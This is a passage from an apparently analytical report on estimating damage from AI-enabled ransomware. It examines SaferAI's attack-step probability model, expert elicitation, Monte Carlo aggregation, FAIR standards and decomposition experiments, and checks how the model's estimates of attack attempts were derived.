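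Murray and colleagues left three of the 14 tactics out of the table. They omitted persistence, which means keeping access for a long time, because a fast attack can succeed without it. They omitted credential access, the theft of passwords, because it overlaps with privilege escalation. The third is avoiding detection, which is essential, but they had already allowed for it when they estimated the other steps.

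Reconnaissance and resource development each have a success probability of 100% because they come before the attempt. A group that struggles with either will make fewer attempts, so the difficulty belongs in the factor for the number of attempts. Good preparation can also make later steps more likely to succeed, so a modeller who fixes these two steps at 100% has to raise the later probabilities to account for it.

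The chain also treats each step as all or nothing, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, a group might lock a firm's files after failing to steal any copies. The probabilities of the steps other than collection and exfiltration multiply to 8.4%, so on these figures about 2% of attempts would end this way. The model counts these attempts as failures, although the victims would still have to recover their systems. Including them would add almost a third to the number of victims with recovery costs. They could belong in a separate scenario for attacks without data theft, but that scenario would also need to be modeled.

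### Small errors in the same direction

Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. An expert who slightly underestimates every step, at 80%, will get 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, less than a third of the true figure, even though each estimate would look reasonable on its own.

In a small experiment that shows how hard such errors are to spot, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model and rewrote the reasons to match. They then sent the model for review to an outside expert who knew that some values might be false. They count the test as a success because the expert objected to all three changes.

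The expert objected only mildly, however, to two of the three changes. Murray and colleagues had raised execution from 50% to 85% and privilege escalation from 70% to 90%, and the expert called both sets of figures a little high. The expert objected more clearly to the third change, which cut collection from 90% to 25%. The two increases together would have raised the probability of success from 6.4% to 14%. A reviewer who checks one step at a time may therefore miss an error that more than doubles the result, so it helps to show reviewers the overall probability as well.

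### Conditional answers and shared causes

Each probability in a chain, like each successive share used to count ransomware groups, has to be conditional on the success of the earlier steps. In the ransomware scenario, a group that has got in and run its software has a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights. At the start of the attempt, its chance of getting that far is only 21%, since the two earlier steps have probabilities of 60% and 50%. If an expert gives the 21% and the modeller multiplies it by the 60% and 50% again, the result is 6.3% instead of 21%, because the modeller has counted the earlier failures twice.

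Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. This is enough if nobody can reach that step without completing all the earlier ones. But they note that attackers do not always follow the catalogue's order and may return to the same tactic several times. It is safer to tell experts to assume that every earlier step has succeeded.

Conditional answers also matter because the same cause can affect several steps. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 30% of the time. The average pass rate for every step is 60%. Multiplying five of these averages gives 8%, but the true share of attempts that succeed is about 30% (half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.3⁵), and almost all of those successes come from the skilled groups.

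An expert who understood the question would give a higher probability for each later step (60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%), because the unskilled groups drop out along the way and those who reach the last step are mostly skilled. These figures multiply to the correct 30%. Real experts may not make this adjustment, particularly if they see each step on a separate form.

The modeller can instead make skill its own component, calculate the chain separately for skilled and unskilled groups, and take a weighted average. A Bayesian network does this for many causes at once. It is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with probabilities for each link. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches one for phishing, in which whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on how well AI can write and how well the company filters its email.

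Such networks quickly become hard to fill in as causes are added. If a yes-or-no event depends on three yes-or-no causes, the modeller needs a probability for each of their eight combinations, and ten causes would require 1,024. Even a simpler model has many possible links between inputs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. They say that most current models assume the inputs are independent, and that modellers seldom justify this assumption.

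The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones. Murray and colleagues describe how to add a shared cause such as skill, yet the ransomware model has no separate component for it. Its narrowly defined scenario reduces the problem, because all the groups in it have similar abilities. The firms these groups attack still differ, and a firm that is careless about one defence is probably careless about others.

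### Double counting and mismatched attacks

Suppose one firm in five notices the intruders and stops the attack, so the intruders have an 80% chance of avoiding this. If the experts on execution and lateral movement each lower the estimate for their own step by a fifth to allow for detection, it is counted twice, and the combined chance of avoiding it falls to 64%. Adding a separate step for avoiding detection would increase the error. If that step were given a probability of 70%, for example, it would cut the probability of success in the ransomware scenario from 6.4% to 4.5%.

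Backups can also be double counted, because a backup that the attackers cannot reach both limits how far they can spread and reduces the damage when they lock the files. Murray and colleagues allowed for backups mainly under lateral movement and tried not to count them again under impact. A modeller can prevent most double counting by listing the ways an attack can fail and assigning each to a single step.

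Experts may also have different attacks in mind. Suppose a fast attack has a 90% chance of getting in but only a 20% chance of spreading before someone notices, while a slow attack has a 30% chance of getting in and an 80% chance of spreading. The fast attack succeeds 18% of the time and the slow one 24%. If one expert estimates the chance of getting in for the fast attack and another estimates the chance of spreading for the slow one, the modeller will multiply 90% by 80% and get 72%, which is far higher than either attack's chance of success.

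Murray and colleagues wrote a detailed description of the attackers, the target and the method, and had the same experts estimate every step to keep the answers consistent. This helps, but the experts still have to fill in many details themselves. For example, when attackers use a tactic several times, each expert has to guess how often they use it and give a single probability that covers every use.

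### Getting ranges from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical estimates from experts, including how uncertain they are. To estimate the effect of AI on the small-firm scenario, Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). In the first round, each expert studies the model alone and gives estimates with written reasons. The organisers then show the group how the answers compare and lead a discussion of the main disagreements. In the second round, the experts can privately revise their estimates. They do not have to agree, because the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

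For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People asked for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the range first and then state their confidence in it reduces this tendency. The same range can then express different beliefs, depending on the stated confidence. If an expert is 80% confident in a range of 40% to 70%, the modeller can treat its ends as the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the expert is only 60% confident, its ends are closer to the 20th and 80th.

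In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on questions whose answers they could check later. They assigned 76 people at random to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals. Discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it revealed where people had understood questions differently.

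The researchers also measured calibration, which is how often the true value falls within an expert's range. If a well-calibrated expert gives ten ranges with 80% confidence, about eight will contain the true value. Very wide ranges make this easy but give a modeller little information, so a good expert also keeps ranges reasonably narrow.

This is good evidence for the procedure, but it does not show that experts can estimate the steps of a cyberattack. Scientists regularly monitor the reef, whereas nobody publishes how often ransomware groups succeed at each step. Cybersecurity experts therefore get less feedback, and modellers cannot easily check the experts' estimates.

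Some of the nine experts in the ransomware study seemed to have trouble expressing their uncertainty. One would usually expect an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely the experts followed this pattern, with 1 being a perfect match, and found scores from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert also apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of it.

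The protocol takes a lot of work. For the small-firm scenario, each expert estimated ten factors that AI might change, at each of five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of four numbers, so two rounds required as many as 400 numbers per expert. The baseline ranges did not go through this process, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an outside reviewer who sees a finished estimate may stay too close to it.

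### Turning ranges into a simulated result

To run a simulation, the modeller has to turn each range into a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of every possible value. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, which can lean towards either end but never go below 0% or above 100%. For quantities such as the number of groups, they use a related distribution called PERT, with a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b. Its mean is:

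mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the number of ransomware groups had to lie between 1 and 40, with a most likely value of 10, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. In the model, however, 1 and 40 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the maximum is above 40 and the mean is probably above 13.5.

The Monte Carlo simulation then goes as follows:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
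3. Combine the values with the joining rules and the risk equation, and record the result.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then read the mean and the percentiles from the recorded results.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes combining experts' estimates mathematically from having the group agree on a single estimate. Using one expert's values for every step in a draw preserves the relationships between those values. Suppose one expert gives each of an attack's two steps a probability of 80%, and another gives each 20%. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging their estimates for each step first would instead give 50% × 50% = 25%.

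A simulation can also produce a very different result from multiplying the most likely values of the steps. Murray and colleagues ran 100,000 draws for attackers using the best AI of autumn 2025, with estimates from simulated experts. The most likely values multiply to 11%, but the most common result in the simulation was 1.6%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 0.4% to 15%.

The difference comes from the shape of the ranges. Initial access, for example, has a most likely value of 66% and a range of 18% to 93%, which extends further below that value than above it. One low value is also enough to make the product small, so a high result requires high values at every step. The baseline figure of 6.4% also comes from multiplying most likely values, so it is probably not the most likely baseline result either.

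### Why the ranges miss extreme losses

A range for the average loss is much narrower than the range of possible losses. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, although the actual harm is zero in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. If experts put the chance between 0.5% and 2%, a simulation of expected harm will give results between $50 million and $200 million. Someone who mistook the $200 million for the damage in a bad year would underestimate that damage by a factor of 50.

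Each draw in the SaferAI simulations reflects uncertainty about the average values of the factors and does not simulate which attacks succeed in a particular year. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation as a possible extension, which would first draw the uncertain averages and then, for each set of averages, simulate how outcomes vary from year to year.

The estimated average may also be too low. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $650,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The mean is about $1.65 million, and the single extreme case accounts for more than half of it. An expert who had studied 100 such attacks would have only about a 10% chance of having seen an extreme one, and would probably put the average near $650,000. The PERT distribution cannot correct this, because no draw can exceed its fixed upper limit.

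Murray and colleagues think their totals are probably too low where a few huge losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. One way is to split successful attacks into ordinary and extreme ones and estimate a probability and an average loss for each. The modeller can then also calculate the chance of at least one extreme loss in a year, which Murray and colleagues think decision-makers may find more useful than an average. If 128 attacks succeed in a year and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being extreme, that chance is 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or about 12%.

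## Deciding how finely to split a factor

The small-firm ransomware model has eleven steps for the probability of success. Murray and colleagues could instead have asked experts for a single probability, or split each step further into the methods attackers use. Five rules help a modeller decide how far to go:

1. Estimate the factor as a whole if records or experts can supply a range narrow enough for the decision.
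2. Split it if there is better evidence about its components than about the whole.
3. Split it if the decision depends on one component, such as the effect of a new defence.
4. Be wary of splitting if the errors in the components are likely to go in the same direction.
5. Stop when the next split would mean guessing how something happens although records already show how often it happens.

These rules are based on two published sets of guidance, the arithmetic of how errors combine, and experiments in which people estimated the same quantity as a whole or in parts.

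### FAIR and the Open Group's standards

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for estimating how much money an organisation will lose to cyber incidents. Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature attempt to put numbers on cyber risk. It arranges risk factors in levels, and an analyst can estimate a factor directly or calculate it from the factors below it. Xin, He and colleagues describe the levels in full in *A cyber risk economics model for organization-wide risk management (CYREM-ORM)*.

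| FAIR factor | Meaning | Calculated from | Nearest equivalent in the risk equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss event frequency | Successful attacks per year | Threat event frequency × vulnerability | Actors × attempts × probability of success |
| Threat event frequency | Attempts per year | Contact frequency × probability of action | Actors × attempts |
| Vulnerability | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Threat capability compared with resistance strength | Probability of success |
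| Loss magnitude | Cost of a successful attack | Direct losses + losses from other people's reactions | Harm per success |

The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes the standards for using FAIR. The main advice in its *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* is to estimate factors at the highest level possible and to move down only when that helps. For example, a company that wants to know how many laptops it will lose next year can look up how many it lost in each of the past few years, without estimating how often thieves come near a laptop and how often they take one.

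The estimate has to be accurate and "usefully precise". Under the standard, a range is accurate if the true value falls inside it, and analysts should aim for this 90% of the time. A range is usefully precise if narrowing it would not change the decision. Suppose a firm is considering a $1 million backup system that would prevent most of its ransomware losses. An expected loss of $3 million to $20 million is precise enough to justify the purchase, but a range of $200,000 to $20 million is not.

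The Open Group gives several reasons for moving down a level. The organisation may have no record of past losses, or its defences may have changed since the records were made. It may have better data on attempts than on losses. It may also want to compare possible defences, which requires a separate estimate of whatever each defence would change.

The standard illustrates the choice with the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone who knows the plays well might say 20 to 40. Someone who knows only a little about the period could assume a career of 10 to 30 years and one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90. Splitting gives the second person a sensible estimate they couldn't make directly, but the first person's range is much narrower. Like the range of 1 to 40 ransomware groups, 10 to 90 is too wide if the errors are independent. If each original range has a 90% chance of containing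 the true value, a 90% range for the product is about 14 to 65.

Lower-level factors can be harder to estimate than higher-level ones. In FAIR, vulnerability is the chance that threat capability exceeds resistance strength. Threat capability is an attacker's percentile rank among all attackers, and resistance strength is the percentile rank of the most capable attacker that the defences could stop. Suppose an analyst places threat capability between the 40th and 80th percentiles and resistance strength between the 50th and 90th, with every value in each range equally likely. The attack then succeeds 28% of the time. Placing resistance strength ten points lower raises this to 50%, and few analysts could say which placement was right.

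TaoSecurity's blog post *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) makes a similar complaint about an early version of FAIR. It points out that a vulnerability estimate derived from two guesses could be more or less accurate than a direct guess. It also questions whether anyone can rate a technical defence against attacks that change every week.

According to The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, most analyses can stay near the top of the taxonomy, and deeper ones take longer. The lower levels are still useful for checking an estimate made higher up. For example, two analysts who disagree about the number of successful attacks may find that they agree about the number of attempts and differ only about vulnerability.

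Under these rules, the small-firm ransomware model could have used three factors instead of four. Past cases suggest about 35 successful attacks per group, which could replace the separate estimates of attempts and the probability of success. Multiplying 10 groups by 35 successful attacks each and $0.8 million per attack gives $280 million a year, compared with $102 million from the four-factor version.

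The shorter calculation is better for forecasting next year's losses without AI, because it relies on fewer guesses. But it cannot show whether AI raises the number of attempts or the chance that each succeeds. Murray and colleagues wanted to know this, so they had good reason to split the factor.

### SaferAI's stopping rules

SaferAI's guidance favours splitting more strongly. Murray and colleagues argue that a small, self-contained quantity is easier to estimate because the expert has fewer things to consider at once. A detailed model can also show which step stops most attacks and where more research would reduce uncertainty most. Tests of AI systems usually measure narrow abilities, so a test is easier to match to a narrow step than to a whole attack.

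They also list three drawbacks of splitting a factor more finely. A detailed model will miss some of the ways an attack could succeed, whereas an expert judging the overall result may allow for them without naming them. Experts who estimate small parts may each imagine a different attack. Each added part also takes up more of the experts' time.

They therefore follow five rules when splitting the probability of success:

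- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model includes each way that AI could affect it.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attackers down different paths, since each path would then need its own estimates.
- Leave out steps that help attackers but are not essential.
- Leave out steps that would fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, because this would count those failures twice.
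- Do not split a step if choosing its parts would introduce more error than letting an expert judge it whole.

The last rule usually applies when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it. Suppose records show that 30% of attempts get into a firm's network. A modeller who wants more detail lists three independent routes and guesses that they work 10%, 8% and 5% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.92 × 0.95), or 21%, which leaves out almost a third of the recorded successes. The modeller could add a leak term to bring the total back to 30%, but the estimate would then be no better than the original record.

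Such a split may still be worth making to find out which route a defence should block. If so, the modeller can keep the 30% as the total and divide it among the routes.

The rules do not settle every case, because the first leads to more detail and the last to less. An expert may give a number for a tiny step without any good basis for it. Jackson and colleagues organised a workshop of 22 specialists, where participants doubted that current data could support very detailed models. They warned that such models can look more accurate than they are while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Where data are poor, they saw more value in combining several weak sources of evidence to find at least the right order of magnitude.

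Adding detail also takes more of the experts' time. The small-firm scenario required up to 400 numbers from each expert, and one more factor would require as many as 40 more from each, or 360 from the panel of nine. Murray and colleagues report that a single model takes experts up to a month of part-time work. Tired experts may give worse answers to every question, including those that were in the model before the split.

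### How errors combine

Suppose a modeller multiplies four factors, and the true value of each probably lies between half and twice its estimate. The accuracy of the product depends on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

If we count the errors in doublings, four independent errors of one doubling each combine by the same square-root rule as the errors in the number of ransomware groups, to give √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4. If all four errors always move together, they add up to 4 doublings, or a factor of 16.

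Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always rise and fall in step. For n factors with the same uncertainty and the same correlation r between every pair, the formula is:

error in the product = (error in each factor)^√(n + n(n − 1)r)

The table applies it to factors that are each known to within a factor of 2.

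| Number of factors | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Errors always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 10 | 32 |
| 11 | 10 | 99 | 2,048 |

Now suppose an expert can guess the whole product directly to within a factor of 10. Splitting it into four factors gives a less uncertain estimate as long as the correlation between their errors is below about 0.59. If the errors are independent, a modeller can multiply up to eleven factors and still have a less uncertain estimate than the direct guess. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit falls to five.

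The comparison changes if the modeller already has a fairly good estimate, such as one known to within a factor of 2. Splitting that risk factor into two components helps only if the modeller knows each component to within a factor of about 1.6 when their errors are independent, or 1.4 when the errors always move together. If each component is only as well known as the original risk factor, splitting makes the estimate worse.

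The formula is a rough guide for probabilities, since a step with an 80% chance of success cannot be twice as likely. It also assumes that all the factors are equally uncertain. If one is far more uncertain than the others, it will account for most of the uncertainty in the result, and splitting the others will make almost no difference.

Errors in the estimates of different factors can be correlated for several reasons. An expert who overrates criminals' skill will probably overrate it at every step. Estimates of two factors may rely on the same company's reports. An AI system that is good at one task is also often good at related ones. Jackson and colleagues give the example of writing malicious software and helping it avoid detection. Experts who underestimate the system are likely to underestimate its effect on both tasks.

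A modeller can estimate the correlations and include them, but each estimate is uncertain, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including them. It is often simpler to use fewer factors, or to run the model twice, once with independent errors and once with strongly correlated ones. If both runs support the same decision, the exact correlations do not matter for that decision.

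Errors in the parts of a split factor can cancel out. If a modeller divides recorded successes by an estimated success rate to get the number of attempts, then multiplies by the same rate, an error in the rate changes the number of attempts but not the total number of successes. In this case, splitting the factor makes the total neither more nor less accurate.

Splitting a factor into parts that are added is safer than splitting it into parts that are multiplied, because errors in the same direction compound when multiplied. If a modeller overestimates the membership of two gangs by 20% each, the total is also 20% too high, but the product of two factors that are each 20% too high is 44% too high. A long list of gangs is therefore less worrying than a long chain of probabilities, provided the list is complete.

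### Polaroid film and postcards

The arithmetic shows the effect of given errors, but measuring how large people's errors are takes an experiment. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. They divided each class at random, so that half of the students estimated a quantity directly and the other half answered smaller questions from which the researchers calculated it.

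One quantity was the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. Students given the split version estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera and the share of those with a Polaroid. They then estimated how many packs each Polaroid owner used and how much of the film was colour. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the smaller questions without knowing the true answers, so they could not steer the calculation towards the correct result.

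The researchers measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect answer has a ratio of 1. The table gives median error ratios. Where it gives two numbers, they are the lowest and highest medians among the two or three groups of students who answered the question.

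| Question | True answer | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families, 1970 | 57 million | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| High school dropouts, 1969 | 2.69 million | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film, 1970 | 51 million | 5.1–21.1 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced, 1969 | 1.8 billion | 9.0–103.2 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest, 1972 | 66.5 million | 351–831 | 148–185 |

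Split estimates did significantly better than direct estimates in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one, by a tiny margin. Splitting also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

Splitting helped most with the quantities the students knew least about. It made almost no difference to their estimates of the number of families, which were already good. Splitting greatly improved the estimates for the postcard question, but even the better of the two split results was wrong by a factor of almost 150.

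Only about 25 students answered each version, and the results varied widely between groups. The median error for direct estimates of tobacco was 103 in one group and 9 in another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that splitting helped than of how much it helped.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked 11 students to split two of the problems themselves and compared them with 11 who received ready-made splits. The students who made their own splits did worse on both problems, though the differences were not statistically significant. With so few participants, the result is weak evidence on whether a modeller or the experts should choose the components.

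### When splitting made estimates worse

In a later study, *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that splitting could make estimates less accurate. They first argued that it should help when the whole quantity is hard to estimate, people make smaller relative errors on the parts, and those errors do not strongly tend to go in the same direction.

Researchers reanalyzed a 1988 study, sorting its problems by the size of the answer and by how much people disagreed about it. For six problems with very large answers and wide disagreement, splitting had reduced the typical error ratio from 99 to 3. For five problems with smaller answers and little disagreement, it had raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

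The researchers had chosen these groups after the original results were known, so they ran a new experiment. They randomly assigned 280 people, who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon, to direct or split versions of ten problems. Six of the problems had answers with at least seven digits, which the researchers called extreme, and four had answers with no more than four digits.

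| Question | True answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
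| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates with large answers and worsened three of the four with small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement for the large answers as about 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the error ratios of the direct and split estimates. Dividing the direct estimate's error ratio by the split estimate's shows how many times smaller the error became, and the median of those results is only about four.

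The individual results are also less consistent than the overall pattern. Among questions with large answers, splitting produced statistically significant improvements only for area, car accidents and wheat. Among questions with small answers, it significantly worsened only the estimate for Argentine immigrants, making the error almost ten times as large.

Splitting failed in that case because people disagreed as much about each part of the problem as about the answer itself, and their errors on the parts were not independent. The middle half of the direct answers covered a factor of 10, while the middle half of the answers built from the parts covered a factor of almost 140. The problem met the condition that the whole should be hard to estimate, but not the conditions about the parts.

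The correct answer to the question about bank failures was small, yet people disagreed about it more than about car accidents or *TV Guide*. Splitting this question did not help either. Wide disagreement about a factor is therefore a reason to look for better-known components, but there may not be any.

Close agreement among estimates can also mislead a modeller into choosing the less accurate method. Three-quarters of the people who estimated the number of car accidents directly gave a figure below about 1.5 million, when the true answer was 24.1 million. Those who answered the smaller questions disagreed more but came much closer.

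People are also poor at noticing mistakes in very large numbers. The 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong report that other papers repeated the mistake without questioning it, although it would have meant thousands of postcards for every person in Philadelphia.

### Applying the experiments to risk models

These results give some support for splitting yearly cybercrime damage into the four factors of the risk equation. The total is a large and unfamiliar number, such as $102 million, while the number of groups and the number of attempts per group are small enough to picture. But the size of a number depends partly on its unit, and a security expert may be more comfortable with millions of dollars than a student is with millions of shoes. Seven digits is therefore not a reliable threshold, particularly since none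 of the answers in the 1994 experiment lay between 4,004 and 3.5 million.

There is less support for splitting further. The small-firm scenario has about ten groups, which is not an extreme number. Whether successive shares improve the estimate of that number depends on how well the modeller knows the shares and the starting total. In the Polaroid problem, students could start from the population of the United States, which most of them knew roughly, whereas the ransomware calculation starts from an uncounted total of 700 affiliates.

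The experiments offer almost no guidance on the eleven steps of a ransomware attack. Students estimated percentages of families or smokers, but nobody estimated the probability of an event given that several others had already happened. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people may struggle with very small probabilities, such as the chance of dying from botulism (about one in 100 million a year), as they do with very large numbers. They did not test this, so their results cannot show whether splitting would help people estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe.

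The participants in these experiments also gave single values instead of ranges. A modeller needs to know whether splitting a factor produces ranges that contain the true value as often as they should, and more accurate best guesses would not guarantee that.

They also don't show whether splitting helps AI forecasters. Murray and colleagues compared their simulated experts with human ones, but both groups had answered questions about the same split model. Murray and colleagues also checked whether the simulated experts gave similar answers when using two different hacking tests. For pairs of results from the same AI systems, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This is a sign of consistency, as Murray and colleagues say, but consistent estimates can still be inaccurate.

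An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of small questions, which removes much of the work of estimating a detailed model. However, it may also make the errors in those estimates more alike. If the same AI system estimates every step, a mistaken assumption about ransomware groups could affect them all, and prompting the system to answer as five different specialists may not remove that assumption.

### One question about total damage

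A modeller could go to the other extreme and ask experts a single question: given what an AI system can do, how much damage will cybercriminals cause next year? The best reason to do this is that experts can allow for how people will react. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals may take it up. As losses rise, firms may spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software.

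Suppose AI doubles the probability of success in the ransomware model from 6.4% to 12.8% and nothing else changes. Expected harm rises from $102 million to about $205 million. If the higher profits also attract 50% more groups, it rises to $307 million. If firms instead improve their backups and cut the harm per attack by 40%, it rises only to $123 million. In this example, these reactions change the estimate more than a modest error in the probability of any one step would.

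Murray and colleagues ask experts how AI would change the number of attackers, but their method leaves out the link between that number and the probability of success. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models describe one likely attack against an assumed set of defences, although attackers and defenders adapt from month to month and even during an attack.

A detailed model can include reactions. The modeller could ask how many groups would take part if 5%, 10% or 20% of attempts succeeded, and then use the answer that matches the success rate in the rest of the model. This adds questions, and it covers only the reactions the modeller has thought of. An expert asked for the total can account for others but may forget them, and a single number doesn't show which happened.

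A second argument for the overall question is that agreement on the parts can hide disagreement about the whole. Two experts might agree on the current number of groups, attempts, success rate and harm per attack, yet expect very different damage next year because one thinks many more criminals will turn to ransomware and the other does not. They disagree about the formula, which the modeller chose. The Open Group's advice to settle disputes at a lower level works only if both experts accept how the model combines the parts.

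Narrow questions make it more likely that experts are answering the same question. If experts are asked about "damage from cybercrime", one may include lost business while another counts only ransoms, and they may be imagining different criminals and victims. Murray and colleagues make almost the opposite point about individual attack steps. They say that experts who judge whether attackers get into a network are all judging the same outcome, however they think it will happen. Both points can be true, because an overall question works well if its outcome is easy to define, and a successful break-in is much easier to define than a year's damage.

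Differences in interpretation can sometimes help. If nobody knows which kind of attack will matter most next year, a panel whose members think of different attacks may cover more possibilities than one that estimates a single detailed scenario. But the modeller needs the experts' written reasons to tell a useful range of views from a misunderstanding.

The clearest benefit of narrow questions is that they show where the risk comes from. A government that hears only that expected damage has doubled cannot tell whether to pursue new criminal groups or help firms protect their networks. Experts could explain their totals in words, but a model with separate factors lets the government change one factor and see how the total changes. This benefit is a good reason to build a detailed model even if its total is no more accurate than a direct estimate.

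The experiments from 1975 and 1994 support only the claim that people can sometimes answer several small questions more accurately than one large one. They did not test whether experts allow for reactions, because the true answers were facts that nobody's reaction could change. They also compared the split version with quick guesses. Few of the students who answered directly in 1975 wrote down any calculations, whereas a security expert asked for total damage could spend days on it and build a private model.

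Murray and colleagues have not compared the two approaches. A fair test would randomly assign security experts to answer either narrow or overall questions about something that will soon be known, such as how many victims a set of ransomware gangs will name over the next six months. Both groups would need the same evidence and time. The researchers could then compare the groups' errors and how often their ranges contained the true number. Until someone runs such a test, a modeller who has the resources to ask both kinds of question should do so, and can use the overall answers to check the detailed model.

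## Combining two estimates that disagree

A modeller can check a single factor by estimating it both top-down and bottom-up. The two estimates rarely match. Averaging them makes sense only if both measure the same quantity, so the modeller should first find out why they differ.

For the small-firm scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attacks that a ten-person ransomware group attempts in a year in three ways and got 150, 350 and 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

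### Three estimates of attempts per group

The bottom-up estimate of 150 attempts a year starts from working time. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of one person's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 5) + (0.25 × 10) = 4.25 days, which they round up to five. With six of its ten members working on attacks, the group could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halve this to three a week, or about 150 a year, because they doubt that such a small group could manage six and they expect members to lose time waiting for one another.

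The top-down estimate of 350 attempts per year starts from past successes. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three successful attacks per affiliate per year. RansomHub, the most active gang in early 2025, carried out 88 attacks in one month. If it had as many affiliates as LockBit, that is a rate of about six per affiliate per year. Two convicted LockBit members had each carried out four to six a year. From these figures, Murray and colleagues estimate three or four successes per person per year. Dividing the midpoint, 3.5, by a 10% success rate gives 35 attempts per person, or 350 for ten people.

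Murray and colleagues derive the figure of 400 from the assumption that the group needs about 12 ransom payments a year, one a month, to support itself and keep its members motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of victims pay, the group has to make 12 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts a year.

Murray and colleagues chose 200 because they gave most weight to working time. They set the low end of the range at roughly a third of that, since estimates of working capacity can easily be wrong by a factor of three. They set the high end somewhat above 400.

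However, they describe 150 attempts a year as the most the group could realistically make, so their most likely value is a third higher than their own limit. That is defensible only if the limit is too low, which it may be. Without the halving, the same calculation gives 312 attempts a year, close to the 350 estimated from past successes. Most of the gap between 150 and 350 therefore comes from one judgement about how well criminals organise their work.

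### Successes per affiliate and successes per person

The calculation that leads to 350 probably contains a unit error. In the same appendix, Murray and colleagues define an affiliate as the whole group of about ten people. The LockBit and RansomHub figures are successes per affiliate, so they already cover everyone in the group. Multiplying them by ten counts the group's successes ten times. Without that step, the estimate from past successes is 3.5 ÷ 0.1 = 35 attempts per group.

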